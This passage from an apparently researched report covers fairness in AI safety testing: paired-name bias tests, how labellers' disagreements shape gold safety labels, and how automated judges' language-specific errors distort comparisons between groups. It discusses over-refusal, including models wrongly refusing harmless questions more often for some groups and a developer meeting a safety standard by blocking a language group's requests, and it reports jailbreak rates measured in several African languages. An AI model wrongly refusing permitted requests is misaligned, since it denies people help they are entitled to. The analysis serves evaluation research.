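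Chatbots vary their answers at random, so some pairs of answers will match a stereotype by chance. Suppose a request for project ideas is equally likely to produce a teaching project or an engineering project, whatever the name. The woman will get teaching and the man engineering in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse will happen in another quarter. The study subtracts the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones, which here gives zero.

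By this measure, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs in a random sample of chats. The rate varied by task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. There was no significant difference in answer quality between genders or races. For GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from the memory feature as when it came from a profile the user had written. The results for race are less certain because GPT-4o's ratings correlated strongly with human ratings for gender (0.86) but only weakly for Hispanic and white names (0.34).

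OpenAI still uses a version of this test. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes more than 600 prompts, each sent after the user has introduced themselves with a typically male or female name, and reports that GPT-5.4 did as well as its two predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI also included a first-person fairness evaluation in its report on GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.4 test is narrower than the 2024 study because it compares only male and female names. Its prompts had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, so OpenAI divides the score by ten to estimate bias in normal use. That factor is doubtful for newer models, which may fail on different prompts than GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024.

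Other researchers have used paired tests to study refusals. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that GPT-4 refused none of the 30 requests for career advice from each of eight identity groups, although the tone of the advice varied. Thirty requests is a small sample, since a model that refused 5% of requests would refuse none of 30 about 21% of the time. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that a stated identity affected wrongful refusals, but less than the choice of model or the type of task did.

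A paired test is only fair if the correct response stays the same after the swap. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) swapped the two identities in requests for humour and measured a 32.7% asymmetry in GPT-4o's refusals for white and Black people. That asymmetry is an error only if a joke has the same meaning in both directions, and many people would say it doesn't. Dialect raises a similar difficulty, because changing the dialect means rewriting the request, which may also change its tone or clarity.

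### What a paired test leaves out

Real users differ in what they ask as well as in their names. Let $w_A(x)$ be the share of group A's harmless requests that are of type $x$, and let $f_A(x)$ be the chance that the model refuses such a request when it comes from someone in group A. Define $w_B(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ in the same way for group B. The gap in over-refusal between the groups is then

$$\sum_x w_A(x)\,[f_A(x) - f_B(x)] \;+\; \sum_x [w_A(x) - w_B(x)]\,f_B(x)$$

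A paired test estimates the difference in the first pair of brackets, which is how the model's treatment of the same request changes with the user's group. It does not estimate the second sum, which arises because the groups ask different things.

Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of harmless questions about medicine doses and 1% of all other harmless questions, regardless of the names in them. If 30% of one group's harmless questions are about doses and 10% of another's, the model wrongly refuses 3.7% of the first group's harmless questions and 1.9% of the second's. A paired test that changes only the name in each question would show no gap, even though the first group is wrongly refused almost twice as often.

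Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that people in different groups write in different styles and about different topics, and that a test that changes only the name can't detect bias arising from these differences. They also cite research reporting that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with limited English. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* adds that many users never share their names, and that details other than names probably affect fairness.

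To measure the whole gap in error rates between groups, a tester needs real requests from people whose group is known, such as volunteers who report it themselves. This would show how large the gap is but not why it exists. A paired test helps identify the cause, but a good result on one shouldn't replace the missing measurement of the whole gap.

### Equal error rates or a minimum for everyone

Once an auditor has error rates for each group, someone must decide which rates are acceptable. One possible standard is that they should be equal across groups. A person with a harmless question shouldn't be refused more often because other members of their group ask harmful ones. This standard also doesn't require the auditor to decide how much failure is tolerable. A 2% failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts doesn't imply a 2% failure rate in use, but comparing groups on those prompts can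 still be informative if the prompts are equally difficult for every group.

The main objection to requiring equal error rates is that a developer can meet the requirement by making a model worse. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a chatbot which never responds has no name bias. Less extreme cases are more likely in practice. Suppose one model gives unsafe responses to 8% of harmful requests from each of two groups, and another gives them to 1% from the first group and 3% from the second. The requirement favours the first model, although both groups would be safer with the second. Equal error rates also still conflict with predictive parity.

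A minimum standard avoids the first problem by setting a ceiling that no group's rate may exceed. With a ceiling of 5% on unsafe responses, the second model passes and the first fails. However, large inequalities can remain below the ceiling. Rates of 0.2% and 4.8% would both pass, even though one group faces 24 times the risk, and a developer would have little reason to lower the higher rate.

Somebody also has to choose the maximum acceptable failure rate. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) declines to prescribe fixed outcomes, such as the 80% ratio in the four-fifths rule, because developers of general-purpose systems can't foresee every use. It recommends disclosing information about a system and testing it under different designs and inputs, so that others can act once they know the context. This is persuasive for a summariser that might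 end up in a hiring process, but less so for instructions on self-harm, which a developer already forbids in nearly every setting. The developer could state the failure rate it will accept in any group for those instructions.

For safety certification, it seems better to make release depend on a minimum standard for each group, and to treat a large gap between groups as a reason to investigate before and after release. The standard has to cover over-refusal as well as unsafe responses. Otherwise a developer could meet it for a small language group by blocking almost everything its speakers ask.

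## Who labels responses as safe, and how labellers disagree

Before an auditor can compare error rates across groups, someone must decide which requests and responses are harmful. Testers record that decision as a gold label, the answer they treat as correct when they score a model, a guard model or an automated judge. If labellers judge harm differently from the people who will use the model, every error rate calculated from those labels is inaccurate, and nobody can tell from the score.

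### How a gold label is made

Most teams start from a written policy that defines what counts as unsafe. Raters, who may be experts or crowd workers hired online, judge each response against the policy. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual number of ratings at three to five per conversation. The most common rating then becomes the gold label.

Teams differ in whom they hire as labellers and how they prepare them. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) used three experts with at least two years' experience in AI safety. Before labelling the full set, they separately labelled 50 samples as harmful, potentially harmful or safe, and discussed their differences until they agreed on every ambiguous case. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, hires bilingual raters from each region, who choose safe, unsafe or unsure in light of local law and social norms.

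Some teams send disputed items to an adjudicator. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two raters chose whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse, and they agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 labels (86%). The other 4,032 went to adjudication, along with 932 where the raters agreed but a separate model gave a different label. Anyone who receives only the final labels can't see which ones raters disagreed on.

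### What a majority vote can erase

Majority voting is good at removing careless mistakes. If five raters each make independent mistakes on 20% of items, their majority is wrong on only about 6%. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark whose labels came from a language model, shows a similar gain with human raters. Ten raters judged each sampled response against the relevant safety rule. Individual raters matched the benchmark's label 72.6% of the time, and their majority matched it 82.7%.

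The same arithmetic works against a small group whose members agree. Suppose 80% of the available raters belong to one group and 20% to another. A response contains an insult that everyone in the smaller group recognises and calls unsafe, but only 10% of the larger group does. Overall, 28% of raters would call it unsafe. If the tester picks raters at random, these are the chances that the majority label will be "unsafe":

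| Raters | Chance of an "unsafe" label |
|---|---|
| 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 25 | 1% |

Hiring more raters makes it more certain that the gold labels won't reflect the smaller group's judgement. Suppose everyone considers 20 of a test's 1,000 responses unsafe, and another 30 contain insults of this kind. With many raters per response, the gold labels would give an unsafe-response rate of 2%, while the smaller group's judgement would give 5%. Balanced recruitment doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the group made up a quarter of the raters instead of a fifth, 33% of all raters would call the insult unsafe, and the majority would still label it safe.

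### DICES: 350 conversations and 123 raters

Aroyo and colleagues built DICES to measure the disagreement that voting hides. They took 350 conversations, each at most five turns long, from a collection of about 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. All 123 raters, who lived in the United States, rated all 350. They answered 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe. (A companion set has 990 conversations and raters in India and the United States.)

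The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latine (Latino or Latina), 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. The ages were less balanced, with 49 raters from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people. The quality checks removed five or six raters from each of the white, Black and Asian groups but no Latine raters, which may have slightly affected comparisons between the groups.

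Just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A trust-and-safety expert also labelled all 350 conversations, and five other experts verified the labels. The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The unsafe-response rate is therefore about 26 percentage points higher with the expert's labels.

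This gap counts against the idea that a large, diverse crowd will be more protective than a company's own staff, at least when a majority vote decides. It doesn't show that the crowd was wrong. The experts came from the team that writes the guidelines for raters, so they knew the company's rules far better.

The group with the most internal agreement differs by measure. Aroyo and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Latine raters had significantly higher alpha than other groups. But when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. A group can score high on this simpler measure just by giving the same answer nearly every time. For example, two raters who each choose "safe" at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items,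 but their alpha would be about zero.

### Testing whether a group shares a view

High agreement within a group may only mean that the items were easy. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore compare it with how well the group's members agree with everyone else:

$$\text{group association} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and all other raters}}$$

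A ratio above 1 suggests that members of a group share a view. If the ratio is below 1, they agree with outsiders more than with each other, so a single label for the group would misrepresent many of them.

To check whether a ratio could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leave the ratings unchanged, and recalculate the ratio, repeating this many times. If few of the shuffled groups have a ratio as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Simpler tests assume that ratings are independent, which is false when the same person has rated 350 conversations.

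On DICES, neither age nor gender had a significant effect by itself. Combinations of race and gender did:

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

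White men and white women show opposite patterns, which a single figure for white raters would hide. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the white men's cohesion to a strong preference for "safe", a label the men chose almost three times as often as "unsafe".

These results are suggestive at best. Only the ratio for white men remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and there were only nine white men. Agreement was also low in every group, and even Latine women, at 0.238, were far from unanimous, unlike the minority in the voting example. The traits that matter also vary with the task. In a second dataset, about 4,300 people in 21 countries rated how offensive social-media posts were, and age and region both had significant effects.

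### Dialect and hate-speech labels

Researchers had already found a clearer case of skewed labels in hate-speech data. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two large collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. One classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. The other wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five labelled datasets, and all five tended to flag African American English more often.

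Sap and colleagues treat the crowd workers' labels as correct when they calculate error rates. But the labels may contain the bias under investigation, as rearrest records may in the COMPAS dispute. If the workers had already marked harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, the true gap in error rates between dialects is larger than the reported one.

Sap and colleagues tested this by changing what raters knew. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different raters in each. Some raters saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some were told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

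| Question | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first column are significant except the one for dialect in the second row. Since the tweets were the same, the information must have changed the ratings. It is less certain that the lower figures are right, because some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white.

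Later work suggested that raters' attitudes are one cause of disagreement. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, while the raters' own race made no difference. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, such raters were also less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A developer that recruited raters by race alone could therefore miss the attitudes that affected the labels.

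### How much a rater's group explains

Recent studies of safety labels find differences between demographic groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected ratings of AI-generated images. Black raters' judgements of bias were closer than other groups' to those of raters applying a company-style policy, and Latinx raters disagreed more about explicit content. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), also about generated images, women gave higher average harm scores than men.

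In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared each demographic group's majority label for the DICES conversations with the overall majority label. Most groups labelled some conversations unsafe that the overall majority labelled safe. When the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, for example, college-educated raters labelled the conversation unsafe, perhaps because they took the suggestion as medical advice, while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that demographic identity causes such differences.

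Other researchers find that demographics are a weak predictor of how an individual will rate. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including DICES. Knowing a rater's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions somewhat, but an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more. For raters who were not in the training data, demographics barely helped. Most of the initial improvement from demographics came from raters with a unique combination of traits, which suggests that the model was using the combination to recognise the person.

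*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of offensive and hateful language. In two of them, no single rater trait had a clear effect on ratings once the analysis accounted for differences between individuals. Combinations of factors, such as a rater's gender and a comment's content, mattered more. In a third dataset, women appeared to give higher toxicity ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution. Maurer and colleagues also split that dataset's raters into two demographically similar halves, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. Two panels with the same demographic balance may therefore give different results.

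Evidence is mixed on how much labellers' socio-demographic traits explain their ratings. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that rich combinations of traits contribute substantially to explaining ratings, even where single traits do not.

Much of this dispute comes from confusing the prediction of a person's rating with finding a group's majority rating. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another, equally large, call a response unsafe. Knowing a rater's group raises the chance of guessing their answer correctly from 50% to 60%, and it accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers. Yet the two groups' majority labels are opposite. Group differences may therefore matter even when they predict individual ratings weakly, though weak prediction is a good reason not to treat one rater as representative of a group.

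### Should a policy decide instead of a vote?

On one view, a safety label should record whether a response breaks a rule, whatever raters think of the rule, so finding the right mix of raters is unnecessary. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation and contrast it with descriptive annotation, which asks raters for their own views. They consider both legitimate but criticise datasets whose creators never chose between them.

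Their experiment assigned 60 people at random to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question as the definition group, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition had no more effect than asking for opinions, so a one-paragraph policy probably leaves most of the decisions to the raters.

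The case for having labellers follow a policy is strong in safety certification, because a developer needs rules that it can apply consistently and that outsiders can read and challenge. A vote among whichever crowd workers signed up has no special authority. But high agreement shows only that labellers applied the policy in the same way. The policy may still suit some groups better than others, and labellers who object to it are told to set their objections aside.

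Experts can also disagree when they follow the same rules. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same rubric to score eight aspects of 360 responses to invented mental-health messages. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists agreed most on attention-deficit disorders and least on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label matters most.

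Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists followed different clinical philosophies. One put immediate safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. An average of their scores may describe a response that none of them would recommend. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such splits are, and rating quality on a five-point scale is harder than deciding whether a tweet breaks a rule. Still, the study shows that training and a shared rubric don't guarantee a stable gold label.

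### Error, ambiguity and real differences in values

Raters may disagree because somebody made a mistake, because the policy is unclear, or because they have different values. To separate these causes in DICES, Oesterling and colleagues used a language model to tag each conversation with factual features, such as "model asks a follow-up question". They then worked out which combinations of features led each rater to choose "unsafe", and compared these with the combinations that led to an expert label of "unsafe".

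Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these responses safe, but the instructions didn't settle either case, so Oesterling and colleagues class these disagreements as ambiguity. They treat consistent differences between demographic groups as differences in values.

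The last two causes overlap. A policy writer who wants to clarify whether changing the subject is an adequate answer to a racist remark has to decide how much a chatbot should challenge its users, and people with different values disagree about that.

Repeated ratings can help identify mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A tester could show raters some items twice, then clarify the policy and have them rate the disputed items again. Disagreement that persists after both steps is more likely to reflect values, though some may still come from unnoticed gaps in the policy.

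### What the remedies cost

Clearer instructions are the obvious remedy for ambiguity, and they cost little per rating because fewer raters are needed when raters are consistent. Most of the expense is in writing the guidelines and training people to use them. Röttger and colleagues cite leaked Facebook moderator guidelines that ran to 300 pages. Detailed guidelines cannot resolve differences in values, but they do make the developer's choice visible.

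A tester can publish the share of raters who chose each label instead of a single label. The insult in the voting example would be reported as 28% unsafe instead of safe. This is more informative, but the same 28% could come from a minority group whose members all objected or from scattered objections in every group. Estimating these shares also takes many ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimates the best number of raters per item for comparing models on DICES. By one error measure, that number rises from 40 to 100 when the analysis tracks how each rater behaves across items. If each rating takes two minutes, the median in DICES, and raters earn $12 an hour, as in BabelSafe, labelling 1,000 responses would cost $2,000 with five raters per response and $40,000 with 100.

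*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests that testers could save money by assigning extra raters only to items likely to divide people. But its models often underestimated disagreement on the items where raters split into opposing camps, so the items that most need extra raters might not get them.

Separate labels for each group show who disagrees, and auditors need this information to measure error rates by group. Collecting these labels requires enough raters in every group, and the raters must disclose personal details. DICES has around 20 raters per group, which is a small sample. If 60% of 20 raters call a response unsafe, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, so it is uncertain which view most of the group holds.

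The tester must then decide how to combine the labels. Oesterling and colleagues propose extending the majority's policy with the patterns that underrepresented groups consider unsafe, which would catch the insult in the voting example. However, their method can only make labels stricter, so it would not correct the raters who labelled harmless African American English as offensive. A developer that used only this method could increase over-refusal for the people it meant to protect.

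Another option is to hire raters from the group that the content affects. Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them. Such raters may recognise threats or reclaimed slurs that others misread, but they are harder to recruit and disagree among themselves. For posts in African American English, *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends including people who speak the dialect or understand that its features aren't inherently toxic. That makes more sense than selecting by race, because the raters' race had no effect on those labels.

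The most useful approach to certification is probably to combine a detailed public policy with labels collected separately from each group of labellers on a sample of responses. The developer would score the model against the policy and report how often each group's majority disagreed with the policy's label, in either direction. If one group disagreed often, the developer would have to explain why it kept the rule, though the disagreement wouldn't prove the policy wrong.

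## How errors by automated judges distort comparisons between groups

Most safety tests produce too many responses for people to label, so testers usually rely on an automated judge. *IndicSafe* used GPT-4o to label more than 60,000 responses. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) paid native speakers of African languages $0.20 for each response they labelled. At that price, three human labels for every *IndicSafe* response would cost about $36,000. An automated judge is much cheaper, but it can make more mistakes in one language than in another, which can create an apparent difference in safety between groups or hide a real one.

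### Checking a judge against people

To check a judge, people label a sample of responses without seeing its verdicts, and the tester counts how often their labels match the judge's. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used 200 responses, of which GPT-4o-mini had labelled 100 safe and 100 unsafe. Two of the researchers labelled all 200 and resolved their disagreements. Their labels matched the judge's on 186 responses (93%). In 13 of the 14 mismatches, the judge had labelled the response safe but the researchers considered it unsafe.

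Other judges are too strict. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people relabelled about 11% of the judge's "unsafe" responses as safe, but fewer than 2% of its "safe" ones as unsafe. Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model, also disagreed with human safety labels on 31 of 300 conversations (about 10%) in *DailySafe* (2026), a test of everyday requests that include images.

A single agreement figure can be misleading. If 5% of responses are unsafe, a judge that labels everything safe will agree with people 95% of the time. Testers therefore need both sensitivity (Se), the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge flags, and specificity (Sp), the share of truly safe responses that it passes. These equal one minus the false negative rate and one minus the false positive rate, respectively.

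The way a tester picks the sample affects both sensitivity and specificity. GPT-4o-mini caught 99 of the 112 unsafe responses in its sample, a sensitivity of 88%. If it flagged only 5% of the responses in another test, and its verdicts were wrong as often as before (1% of flags and 13% of passes), then out of every 1,000 responses it would flag about 50 unsafe ones and pass about 124. Its sensitivity would be only 29%. Balancing the sample is sensible, because a random one may contain few unsafe responses, but the tester has to reweight the counts before calculating sensitivity and specificity.

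### A false gap and a hidden one

Suppose a share $r$ of a test's $N$ responses is truly unsafe. The judge correctly flags $Nr \times \mathrm{Se}$ responses and wrongly flags $N(1-r)(1-\mathrm{Sp})$. Adding these and dividing by $N$ gives the measured unsafe rate:

$$m = r\,\mathrm{Se} + (1-r)(1-\mathrm{Sp})$$

Here are two hypothetical comparisons between groups:

| Comparison | Group | True rate | Se | Sp | Measured rate |
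|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | A | 5% | 95% | 99% | 5.7% |
| False gap | B | 5% | 70% | 95% | 8.25% |
| Hidden gap | A | 5% | 95% | 99% | 5.7% |
| Hidden gap | B | 10% | 50% | 99% | 5.9% |

In the first comparison, the model is equally safe for both groups, but its measured rate of unsafe responses is almost one and a half times as high for group B. The judge misses more of group B's unsafe responses, which by itself would lower the measured rate. But it also wrongly flags 5% of the group's safe responses, which are 19 times as common as unsafe ones. These false alarms account for 4.75 of the 8.25 percentage points in group B's measured rate. When unsafe responses are rare, a small loss of specificity distorts the rate more than a large loss of sensitivity.

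In the second comparison, group B truly receives unsafe responses twice as often, but the measured rates barely differ. With equal numbers of responses from each group, the judge would agree with people 96% of the time, so a tester who checked only that figure would have no reason to suspect a problem.

A judge that is equally inaccurate for both groups does less damage. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

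$$m_A - m_B = (\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1)(r_A - r_B)$$

A judge with the same error rates in both groups shrinks a real gap between them. It can't create a gap, and it can reverse one only if its flags are worse than chance. False gaps arise when error rates differ between groups, a problem epidemiologists have studied since the 1950s. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies their result to language models. The bias in a comparison equals the difference between the two groups' signed errors, meaning how far each measured rate lies above or below the true one. In the false-gap example, these errors are +0.7 and +3.25 points, so the comparison is off by 2.55 points.

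### Correcting the measured rate

If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity for a group, solving the first equation for $r$ recovers the true rate:

$$r = \frac{m + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

For group B, the formula gives 0.0325/0.65, or 5%, in the false-gap example and 0.049/0.49, or 10%, in the other. Rogan and Gladen proposed it for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for language models. It assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out.

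In practice the tester has to estimate both figures from human labels, and small errors in them can change the corrected rate a lot. Suppose the tester measures specificity for group B in the false-gap example on 100 safe responses. If the true specificity is 95%, the estimate could easily be 92% or 98% by chance. The corrected unsafe rate would then be 0.4% or 9.2%, instead of 5%.

Correcting for a judge's errors magnifies any error in the measured rate, and more so for weaker judges, because the denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is smaller. With sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. When the denominator is zero, the judge's flags carry no information and no correction is possible. Lee and colleagues estimate that, for a judge with error rates of 10% and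 30%, it takes about 200 human labels to produce a confidence interval 10 points wide, even with unlimited test responses. That interval is too wide to separate a 5% rate from a 10% one, and the tester needs human labels for every group.

Measuring the judge's accuracy once, in English, and reusing it for other languages saves money. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is truly unsafe, but it can fail badly if they also depend on the language. In the hidden-gap example, correcting both groups' rates with the judge's accuracy figures for group A gives 5% and 5.2%, so the real gap stays hidden.

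Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this distortion, though between two models rather than two groups of people. For one judge grading answers to biology exam questions, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using the same accuracy figures for both models made the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on each model before sharing figures between them, which removes much of the saving. The same advice should apply to comparisons between languages.

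Another approach, prediction-powered inference, avoids dividing by a small number. People label a random sample of a group's responses, and the judge labels all of them. The estimate is

$$\hat r = h + \lambda\,(m - m_s)$$

where $h$ is the unsafe rate according to people in the sample, $m_s$ is the judge's rate in the same sample, and $m$ is its rate on the full test. Say people call 6% of the sample unsafe, while the judge flags 9% of it and 8.25% of the full test. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 6 + (8.25 − 9) = 5.25%. The sample happened to contain slightly more flagged responses than usual, so the formula moves the human figure down a little.

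The tester chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, an improved version of this method stayed reliable as the judge got worse, while the 1978 formula with shared accuracy figures did not. Lee and colleagues object that such methods can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the test data, which is a good reason to draw a separate random sample from each group. Adjusting a judge group by group doesn't remove the need for these samples, because *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that its method may not protect groups missing from the human-labelled data.

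### Measured accuracy by language

Akinode and colleagues measured how well three automated judges agreed with native speakers in six African languages. Five models answered the same 50 harmful prompts in each language, giving 1,500 responses in total. Three native speakers per language labelled each response "jailbroken" (it fulfilled the harmful request), "refused" or "deflected" (it did neither, usually because the model hadn't understood). The table gives each judge's agreement with the speakers' majority label.

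| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

GPT-4.1, the judge used for the benchmark's main results, agreed with people more often than the other two judges did in Swahili and less often in every other language. (Onuoha and colleagues give its figure for Hausa as 69.4%.) Its agreement was 22 points higher in Swahili than in Igbo, while Opus 5's was 5 points higher. All three judges agreed with people least often in Amharic, the only one of these languages written in a non-Latin script.

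These figures measure agreement, not sensitivity or specificity, so a judge that confuses "refused" with "deflected" scores lower even though the unsafe rate is unchanged. But the published counts suggest that some errors do affect comparisons between languages. GPT-5.2 looks safer in Hausa than in Igbo when GPT-4.1 labels the responses, but much less safe in Hausa when native speakers do. Across the full set of prompts in each language, GPT-4.1 labelled about 8% of the Hausa responses and about 12% of the Igbo ones as jailbroken. On the 50 prompts that people checked, native speakers labelled 34% of the Hausa responses and 12% of the Igbo ones as jailbroken.

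That comparison uses only a subset of 50 prompts, although Akinode and colleagues describe it as representative, and the Hausa speakers may have been stricter than the Igbo speakers. But the prompts were the same in both languages, so an unusually harmful selection is unlikely to explain why only the Hausa rate rose so much. For this model, the ranking of the two languages seems to depend on who did the labelling.

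A shortage of digital resources in a language doesn't explain every difference in judge accuracy. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes in ten languages. The automated judge disagreed with human labellers most often in Japanese (18.9% of responses), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The figure for Swahili was 5% or less.

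The automated judge's most common error was passing responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human labeller considered it an endorsement.

Differences in the prompts may explain part of the variation between languages. Attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested them, but the Cantonese test did not include them. Most languages also had few labellers, so one strict labeller could have raised a language's figure.

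Judges did worse when the institutes tested agents. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the rate at which judges disagreed with people ranged across languages from 15% to 36% for one model and from 23% to 41% for another. Onuoha and colleagues note that Swahili was among the three languages with the most disagreement, although it was among those with the least in the earlier chat test. A judge that is accurate in a language on one kind of task therefore needs to be checked again before it scores another kind.

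Even without human labels, a tester can run two judges on the same responses and see whether the gap between languages changes. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) did this with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, on about 315 responses per language from a small Llama model. GPT-4o flagged 9 English and 34 Korean responses as unsafe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 8 and 49. The gap between the two languages is about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 13 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper calls the differences between its judges minor, which is fair for the totals but not for comparing these two languages.

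Many multilingual studies don't report enough for readers to detect such problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that never compared their judge with human labels, and others that reported only one agreement figure for all languages combined. Bilingual speakers checked 5% of the labels in *IndicSafe*, with a kappa of about 0.64 across all languages. That is respectable overall, but the kappa for one of the languages could be much lower.

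In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, a small guard model flagged none of 75 responses in English and between 5 and 8 of 75 in each of five other languages. The difference is statistically significant, but the guard model's errors could explain it. By the measured-rate formula, a guard model with a specificity of 100% in English and 91% in the other languages would flag about 7 of 75 responses in each of those languages even if every response were safe. The note acknowledges that nobody checked the guard model's accuracy in each language.

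### Dialect and informal writing

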